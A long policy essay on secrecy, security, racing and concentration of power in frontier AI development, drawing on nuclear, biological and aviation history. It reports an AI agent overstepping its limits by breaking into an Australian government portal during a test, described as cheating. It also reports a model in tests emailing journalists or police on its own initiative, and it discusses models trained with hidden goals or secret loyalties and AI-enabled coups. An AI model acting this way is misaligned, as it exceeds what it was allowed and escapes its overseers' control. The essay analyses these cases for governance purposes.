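Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, joined its bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence. The British cleared him, and the Americans accepted that clearance. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos on the implosion design for the plutonium bomb. By June 1945 he had given a Soviet courier a detailed description of the device that the laboratory tested the following month. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after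 American codebreakers had found evidence pointing to him in Soviet messages.

Compartmentalisation could not stop Fuchs, because he needed the secrets to do his job. It did limit another spy at Los Alamos, David Greenglass, a machinist who could supply only rough sketches. Compartmentalisation reduces what most employees can betray, but a project needs people who understand the whole design.

Compartmentalisation also created a danger. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his memoir, *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), that staff at Oak Ridge did not know that enriched uranium could start a chain reaction if they stored too much of it together. The Army had not wanted to tell them what the material was for. Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the Army explained, and the engineers then changed their plans.

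### Information that is secret from birth

In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces how American nuclear secrecy grew. Scientists began it themselves, and by 1940 physicists in the United States were withholding papers on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use them. The Army imposed much stricter rules during the war, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave secrecy a permanent legal basis.

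The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which covers information about the design of atomic weapons and the production of their materials until the government declassifies it. Such information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call it "born secret" because no official has to decide to classify it, as is normally required for a document.

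In 1979 the government used this doctrine to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The author, Howard Morland, had worked from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so the courts never settled whether the doctrine is constitutional.

Congress could apply the same doctrine to methods of training AI. A graduate student who discovered a better method would hold a state secret without having signed anything. The doctrine would also be harder to enforce than it was for bombs. Anyone who learned how to build a bomb still needed uranium or plutonium, but many universities and companies already own chips that can train a modest AI model.

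### Guarding the weights

Model weights are easier to guard than methods. RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 experts in security and AI, notes that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. Most employees can use the weights through software that does not let them copy the files. The model's architecture, the structure that exists before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many more people need to know it.

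The size of the weights gives defenders time. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the developer limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold them to one megabyte per second. A thief would need about 23 days to copy the weights over that connection, but could copy a written description of a new training method in under a second.

A later RAND report on this second problem covers what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind progress in AI. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Guarding a data centre would not stop someone like Fuchs, who stole information of this kind.

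The 2024 report also set out five levels of security, which developers and their assessors still use. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should withstand organised criminals and dishonest employees, level 4 the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies, and level 5 those agencies' top-priority operations. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report by Irregular, a co-author's company, counts 38 distinct attack methods. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft published in 2026, begins to turn level 5 into requirements for data centres, and claims only that a system meeting them "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers.

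Outsiders cannot easily tell which security level a developer has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could give only a personal estimate because the information was not public, and added that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave its systems, but did not claim protection against sophisticated insiders, the threat Fuchs posed. In 2026 it decided to delay training its next model, mainly to better secure the weights, which suggests that it still saw serious gaps.

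RAND points out that companies have to keep commercial models available online, which limits how far they can isolate them. A state programme with no customers would have a clear advantage because it could cut its model off from the internet. A company could do the same with a model it used only internally, so the advantage doesn't depend on public ownership.

### What secrecy costs other inventors

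During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 inventions to be kept secret, including some in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Their inventors could not publish their work or obtain a patent, and had no right of appeal. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the end of the programme to measure its effects. Almost all the remaining orders ended on November 30, 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could have stayed secret for five years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months.

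Gross compared secret patents with open ones from the same field and year, and tested whether the gap between them depended on how long the secrecy lasted. Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference appeared mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed other inventors' work more than it suppressed the ideas. Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved away from the affected fields, small firms most of all, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

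Government research contractors suffered no detectable loss of citations, possibly because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted suppliers. A state AI programme could similarly reduce the harm from secrecy by letting vetted outside researchers see its results.

The orders also seem to have kept inventions secret. Gross traced new technical words from the titles of secret patents and found that they rarely appeared in books until 1945, when their use jumped. He did not estimate how much this secrecy helped the war effort, so his results cannot show whether the orders' benefits outweighed their harms.

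Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, studied the restrictions that a private company, Celera, placed on its human genome data. Celera raced the public Human Genome Project and published its draft in 2001. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but a firm that wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, which happened by 2003 for all 1,682 genes in the study.

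About 3 percent of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test by 2009, compared with 5.4 percent of other genes sequenced in the same year. The gap existed partly because the public project had targeted the most promising genes first. To account for this, Williams also followed the same genes before and after their release, and compared Celera genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003. She concluded that the restriction reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

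Celera restricted access to its data but did not hide it, so total secrecy might have done more damage. But Celera may have entered the race because it hoped to sell the data, and its entry probably sped up the public project. Williams measured the harm the restriction did once Celera had entered, and left open whether science would have been better off without the company.

### The Chernobyl control rods

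In late 1983, engineers starting a new reactor at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, found that lowering its control rods could briefly speed up the nuclear reaction. Control rods normally slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons, but each of these rods had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, water filled the space beneath the graphite. As the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed out this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived.

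The reactor's designers sent out a letter about the effect on February 2, 1984, and its mailing list includes the head of the Chernobyl plant, which had reactors of the same family. The letter, published in translation by the enthusiasts' website Forgotten Chernobyl, contradicts the frequent claim in popular accounts that nobody warned Chernobyl. The designers wrote that engineers had already seen a slightly smaller effect at Chernobyl's own units 3 and 4. They called this a known phenomenon, expected partly lowered rods to mask it, and recommended limiting how many rods operators raised completely. They also proposed design changes that would remove the effect.

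The warning did not reach the operators. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, they did not know that their test on April 26, 1986 could make Chernobyl's unit 4 explode. They had raised most of the control rods. When they pressed the emergency stop, the descending rods probably helped cause the power surge that destroyed the reactor.

In August 1986, Soviet experts told an international meeting that Chernobyl's operators had broken the rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers found this plausible. The agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) put more blame on the control rods and on poor communication between designers, operators and regulators. The chairman of a later Soviet inquiry told Nuclear Engineering International that the design bureau and its scientific supervisors had refused to give him the data the reactor's instruments had recorded.

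### Anthrax and plutonium

On April 2, 1979, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took hospital records. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the leak would have exposed an illegal programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims they could trace had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory that day. A doctor who believed the official story would have looked for people who had eaten bad meat rather than people who had been downwind.

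The United States hid some radiation experiments on people, though these broke no treaty. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handled it, and did not tell most of them what the injections contained. In 1995 a committee appointed by President Clinton reported on nearly 4,000 radiation experiments that the government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive material that were unlikely to cause harm. The committee found that officials had kept some records secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. In a 1947 memorandum, an official told staff to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

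### OpenAI's email to Australia

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages, reports that OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by August 12. On September 10, they wrote to the agency's inbox for public tip-offs, where staff began to deal with the message 36 hours later.

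According to the email, the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. OpenAI had known about the weakness in the government system for at least 29 days before the system's owner did.

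Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts. He apologised and promised to give notice in future even when the facts were incomplete. By then, OpenAI had reported a newer breach in New South Wales within 48 hours. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the email.

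The Australian government was also cautious about publicity. On September 18, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. The prime minister announced the breach later that month and complained that the company had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*.

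One case is weak evidence about private firms in general, even if a delay of weeks is mild beside thirteen years of lies about anthrax. OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack when it found the Medicare breach, so it had more reason than usual to disclose it. By contrast, in 1984 the chemical company DuPont found PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, in public drinking water near its West Virginia plant and did not tell the federal regulator. In 2005 it paid $16.5 million to settle complaints that it had withheld this and other information about the chemical.

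### Reporting an accident without revealing the design

An organisation could keep its designs secret and still report its accidents. The American officials who hid the plutonium injections could have told the patients without helping a foreign bomb-maker. Chernobyl's managers could have explained the fault in the rods to their operators in a few sentences. At Sverdlovsk, though, any honest account of the accident would have revealed what the laboratory was for. Managers can say less about accidents the more illegal or embarrassing their programme is.

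While the breached Medicare portal was online, details of its weakness could have helped other hackers. That was a good reason not to publish them, but not to withhold them from Services Australia. Once the agency took the portal offline, that argument for not informing the public was much weaker.

It is harder to disclose an accident while keeping the design secret when other developers need to know why the failure happened. A company need not reveal anything valuable to report that its agents cheated by breaking into a website. To explain why they cheated, it may have to describe how training rewarded them, and RAND considers that kind of insight hard to protect. A full explanation could help rivals build a stronger model as well as a safer one.

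A developer could tell victims at once what happened to them, give outside inspectors the full technical record, and send other developers enough detail to check for the same fault. State programmes already limit who sees what, and could give the full record to inspectors with security clearances. But officials who fear a lawsuit may classify information to avoid one, as the 1947 memorandum shows, so somebody else would have to approve each omission.

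### Two experiments on disclosure

Researchers could test how well accident reports can describe faults without revealing designs. They would remove the confidential details from reports of real AI incidents and give the edited reports to two groups of engineers. The first group would try to reconstruct the training method or repeat the attack. The second, working at different developers, would look for the same fault in their own systems. If the first group usually failed and the second usually succeeded, developers would have little reason to withhold such reports.

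Known cases are a poor sample for judging whether governments or companies stay silent for longer, because the incidents they hid most successfully are still unknown. To find out, inspectors would have to draw incidents at random from the internal logs of public and private laboratories and measure how long each organisation took to tell the people affected. They would also need to find incidents that staff never logged, for example through confidential interviews or records held by victims. The Medicare portal break-in would still have been hard to find, because the portal's owner had not noticed it.

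## How the number of projects affects rivalry and power

A company or government that fears losing to a rival may skimp on safety to finish sooner. Merging projects leaves fewer rivals to fear, but it also gives more power to whoever runs the merged project.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study the first problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

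Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. Enmity ranges from e = 0, where a team does not care who wins, to e = 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's is higher than the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing less than s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth almost s − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of success. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team values that success at 1 − e. The leader can raise its safety until the two options are equally good:

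s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader takes every precaution and s = 1.

With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4 and expect a payoff of nearly 0.4, compared with 0.3 if that team stayed behind. Doubling the enmity to e = 1 with the same lead halves the leader's safety level to 0.2.

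The number of teams and what they know also affect the danger. The model draws each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with skimping on safety. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
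|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean a closer race. In this example, the average gap between the top two teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But adding teams can make disaster less likely when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

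More surprisingly, information about rivals' progress can increase the danger, because a team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. This is a reason for caution about publishing how fast a developer is progressing, as METR did for Anthropic in November. It does not count against publishing accident reports, which reveal less about who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement, and that open information can be safer than private information when skill and enmity are both low.

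The model's percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. It assumes that teams understand the danger, choose their precautions once and face no regulator. It also assumes that safety always slows development, although a company may win customers with an AI model that behaves reliably.

### Merging companies but not countries

Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.95, and a Chinese company has 0.8. Let enmity be 0.5 between the American companies and 1 between companies from different countries. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between all teams, but their reasoning also works for each pair. The leader could choose a safety level of 0.2 if the Chinese company were its only rival (a lead of 0.2 divided by an enmity of 1), but the other American company limits it to 0.1 (0.05/0.5).

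If the American companies merged and their capability stayed at 1.0, the domestic limit would disappear and safety would rise to 0.2. The chance of disaster would fall only from 90 to 80 percent, because the race with China would continue. Pooling chips could raise safety further, to 0.5, if it increased the American lead to 0.5. But if China merged its own companies in response and cut the lead to 0.1, safety would return to 0.1.

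Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) examines whether centralising AGI development would lengthen the American lead over China. Pooling computing power would speed up the project, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. China might centralise too, or try to obstruct the project by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Even with a longer lead, officials who had set up the project to beat China might be unwilling to pause it.

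The benefit at home may also be smaller than it first appears. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and a regulator could slow separate companies without merging them. Companies also compete in ways that improve safety, by scrutinising each other's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible. Forethought does not claim to know whether these safety benefits outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

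A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help in defending them. It would also be a more valuable target, and rivals might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought therefore expects centralising to do more to protect model weights from minor thieves than from China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to steal them. The US government could also provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them.

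### How one project gathers power

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power, and gives three reasons. The project would have more chips, money and staff than any company has now, and no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. With no rival to take its customers, it would also have less reason to sell its best models, and could keep them for itself while everyone else used weaker tools. Finally, it would be closer to the government, because a president has limited time to deal with AI developers and could work much more closely with one than with five.

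These conditions would make it easier for a small group to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone with access to the training process could make a model secretly loyal to a person or group, so that it behaved normally until they needed it. A group with exclusive access to the strongest models could use them to plan a takeover, break into computer systems or design weapons.

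Coups have always depended on people who might refuse to take part. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused and the coup collapsed within days. People asked to help can also warn outsiders. If AI systems did their work, plotters would need fewer people, and the systems would refuse or report an order only if someone had trained them to.

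AI systems can show some of this independence. In tests described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes emailed journalists or law enforcement when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing and had the tools to act. But whoever controls training can remove that behaviour, and a developer has good reason to discourage it, because a model that reports people on weak evidence is dangerous too. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties and giving several groups access to the most powerful systems.

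Forethought accepts that a single project could have checks and balances. For example, it could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. But such rules would only be policy, and the project could abandon them later, whereas a company that stops serving its customers can lose them to a rival.

For this reason, Forethought leans against centralising but calls the question very unclear. The conclusion depends partly on the chance that AI itself escapes human control, which the note puts below 10 percent. Someone who thought loss of control and dictatorship equally bad should oppose centralising if it cut the chance of losing control from 8 to 7 percent but raised the chance of a dictatorship from 3 to 6 percent. With the same rise in the chance of dictatorship, that person should support centralising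 if it cut the chance of losing control from 40 to 30 percent. Forethought would also reconsider if regulators proved unable to restrain competing companies, or if only a single project could protect its model weights.

### Power in a few private hands

Private development does not guarantee that power is widely spread. Five companies build most of America's frontier AI, and a few people control some of them. Davidson and colleagues count company executives among the people who could attempt a coup. Executives could do this without first winning an election, by building a hidden loyalty to themselves into models that their company sold to the army.

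Competing companies may also be less independent than they look if they have the same large shareholders. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25 percent of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. These firms invest mainly on behalf of other people and have shown no sign of planning to seize power.

One company could also pull far ahead of the rest if AI took over most of its research. Forethought suggests limiting the lead by requiring the company to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. That would keep competitors close but give thieves more places to steal a powerful model from. If Armstrong and colleagues are right that a narrow lead leaves less room for caution, it would also make the race more dangerous. But a company far enough ahead to be cautious may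 also be strong enough to dominate everyone else.

The rising cost of training will probably reduce the number of companies, though not necessarily to one. If the market brings in $250 billion and each developer must spend $100 billion, two can make a profit. Two companies would check each other better than one agency would, if each could see enough of the other's conduct to expose it. A government agency has a different advantage, which is that legislators and courts can replace its leaders for reasons unrelated to profit. That advantage would be worth little if the agency's leaders also controlled the systems that enforced the courts' orders.

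### Sabotage between states

A country that expects to lose the race can try to stop the leader instead of catching up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the major powers may soon deter each other in this way. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence could start with spying and covert damage to a training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Knowing this, each side would avoid an attempt at dominance. The three writers deny that they are calling for attacks.

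On this view, a national project invites sabotage. Aschenbrenner's guarded site would show China what the United States intended and where to strike, while an attack on one of several companies would leave the others working. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the related objection that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it.

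Mutual sabotage would keep the peace only under narrow conditions. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security would have to be strong enough to keep model weights from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. The second condition would no longer hold if a state programme could keep out the best intelligence agencies, or if a new method let developers train powerful models on a few hidden chips.

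Rendall and colleagues doubt that either side would attack soon. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction will not risk a war over it, especially against a country with nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks might not do enough damage. That could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The other side might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby.

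The closest precedent suggests that sabotage is more likely to delay a programme than to end it. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and later installed thousands more. A delay of a few months could matter much more in AI, but an AI developer could restart from a saved copy of its model, whereas Iran had to build new machines.

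### China's mixture of state and market

China does not run its AI development as one state project either. In its 2017 *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, the State Council set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government pays for much of the supporting industry. A third national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), mostly from the treasury and state banks.

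Private companies do much of the work on the models. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund and belongs mainly to its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In January 2025 it released the reasoning model R1 and published its weights for anyone to copy. Alibaba and several younger companies have also released open models in quick succession. These companies choose their own designs and release dates, and learn from outside users much as American companies do.

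The Chinese state controls the public release of AI more tightly than Washington does. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials are mainly concerned with political content. The rules exempt models not offered to the public, so they do not cover the internal testing that caused the worst American incidents of 2026. The government also has informal power over company owners. In 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its founder criticised them in public.

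The Chinese government sets the direction, supplies money and can stop a company, but private owners make most other decisions. It could probably merge Chinese laboratories faster than the American government could merge its own country's, because Chinese companies have weaker legal means to resist. A merger in the United States might therefore lead to a Chinese one within months.

Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. China's open-weight models fit the view that it is not racing,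 because a country trying to monopolise a weapon would not give it away. But a company that is behind also has commercial reasons to publish its weights, and could keep its next model secret if it caught up. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start racing if it believed the United States already was.

### Sharing a project between countries

Only a project that included the rival states could end the race between them. One possible template is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Member states pay according to the size of their economies, and each has one vote on CERN's council. Bostrom argues that an AI laboratory would find it hard to copy CERN's openness. CERN publishes its discoveries, so spies pose little threat to it, but an AI laboratory with staff from many countries would have to keep unsafe models from leaking.

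The other model is Intelsat, the organisation that Western countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use, and received a financial return. The American share was about 61 percent at first and fell as other countries gained influence. A second chamber gave each country one vote, and some decisions needed large majorities. Such a system would give the United States more reason to join than a system of one vote per country would, and would give its partners more than an American project would.

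Neither model prevents competition. The Soviet Union and its allies created a rival network, Intersputnik, and several countries launched their own satellites. Bostrom points out that a joint AI project would likewise need a separate agreement to ban national and private projects, and doubts that countries would accept one at present.

An alliance of friendly countries would be easier to arrange. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies carry out the largest training runs together at secure sites. They would begin with a pilot, invest more if it worked, and later absorb their remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries. The main incentive would be access to advanced chips. Belfield notes that one to three companies control many steps in making these chips, while each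 type of nuclear equipment under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The incentive would weaken if developers learned to train frontier models with fewer chips. Until the adversaries agreed, China would see the alliance much as it would see an American project with more money.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. That March, a committee led by the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended that an international authority own or manage the world's uranium and the plants that could produce bomb material. Countries could run safer activities under licence. Any national uranium plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out whether its purpose was peaceful.

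Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto.

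The two sides disagreed mainly about whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to open their mines and factories while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviets were secretly building bombs, which they were, with help from Klaus Fuchs. Soviet leaders also expected Western countries to hold a majority in the new authority. In December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

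Historians disagree about whether better terms could have succeeded, since Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever Washington offered. AI would raise the same problem of who gives up an advantage first. An American developer would not want to hand over its best model before China admitted inspectors, and China would not want to reveal its data centres while the developer kept the model. The two sides could take smaller steps in turn, such as exchanging lists of data centres and then admitting inspectors to one site each. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if proposals for shared control failed, because neither side would have to stop its own project.

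### Testing the claims about rivalry and power

Outside researchers could use developers' records to test whether a close race makes developers less careful. For each new model, they would need to know how long the developer spent on safety tests, which warnings it left unresolved, and how far the model was ahead of its nearest rival. They would have to compare models with similar abilities, since more dangerous models need more testing. If American companies cut testing when another American company caught up but not when a Chinese one did, merging the American companies would probably make development safer. If they also cut testing when a Chinese company caught up, a merger would help much less.

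Experiments could also test whether competing companies would detect secret loyalties in each other's models. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a first attempt, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and four teams tried to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Rivals normally have only a customer's access, so they may be a weaker check than Forethought expects. But the hidden goal was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers, and a loyalty to a person might be easier or harder to find. A fuller trial would plant such loyalties and compare how often they are found by inspectors inside one large project and by those at several competing companies.

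China's response to an American national project is harder to test, because the United States can start such a project only once. War games with former officials from both countries could show which American steps looked most threatening, but the players would not face the real consequences of their choices. Intelligence agencies could watch for Chinese steps towards a merger, such as an order to pool chips or to stop publishing weights. If China took those steps only after Washington had centralised, the evidence would come too late to inform that decision.

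## Who can stop the builder

A company or state leading the race to build a dangerous technology is easier to trust if someone else can make it stop. That person or agency needs legal authority, early warning of the danger and no strong reason to ignore it. The builder also needs a way to contest an order to stop, because an official who can block dangerous work can also block safe work to punish a critic. Two American regulators had the authority but failed to use it in time. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted the industry it regulated to grow, and the Federal Aviation Administration relied on a manufacturer's own staff to check the company's aircraft.

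### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and bomb factories. A second law, in 1954, let private companies own reactors if the AEC licensed them. It required the five commissioners both to encourage a nuclear power industry, which they did partly by helping to pay for early plants, and to protect the public from it. If they refused a licence on safety grounds, they held back the industry they were supposed to build.

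Congress supervised the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a body of nine senators and nine representatives. Unlike other joint committees, it could write bills, and the AEC had to keep it fully informed. Most of its members wanted more reactors sooner, and several came from states with large atomic sites, such as New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee. Other members of Congress had little basis for challenging them because so much of the subject was secret.

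In 1956 the AEC's expert advisers reported that they didn't have enough evidence to say that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The AEC gave the builder a construction permit anyway and withheld the report. Even the Joint Committee objected to the secrecy, and in 1957 Congress required the AEC to publish such reports. Labour unions sued to stop the work, but in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit, partly because the AEC would have to judge the plant's safety again before it could operate. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

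The AEC lost its credibility over the next few years. In 1965 government scientists updating an earlier study estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people, compared with 3,400 in the original. The AEC did not release this work until 1973. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's narrow way of reviewing environmental damage "makes a mockery" of the law. Around the same time, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core. At hearings the AEC held from 1972 to 1973, scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety rules.

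In October 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection, and a new energy research agency took over development and the weapons work. The oil crisis had helped the bill advance, because President Nixon wanted an agency devoted to new energy sources. Congress stripped the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of its powers in 1977.

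After the split, the regulator had a single duty, but it inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of their habits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the new agency. Separating the two jobs was probably necessary, but changing the law was not enough to make the regulator independent.

### Boeing's inspectors

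The FAA cannot match the technical staff of the companies it regulates. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to the View from the Wing blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*. The FAA therefore delegates some checks to Boeing employees, who legally represent the government in that role.

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to tip the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it force the nose down repeatedly. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much stronger and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about this change, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.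 In 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people (Travel Extra, *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX*, 2026). After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, foreign regulators who had no part in Boeing's certification grounded the MAX before the FAA, the agency responsible for it. China acted within a day, European regulators the day after that, and the FAA on the third day.

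In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. They blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, faulty assumptions about how pilots would react, Boeing's concealment and its influence over FAA managers, and conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated wrongly, and he called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and did not report it. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

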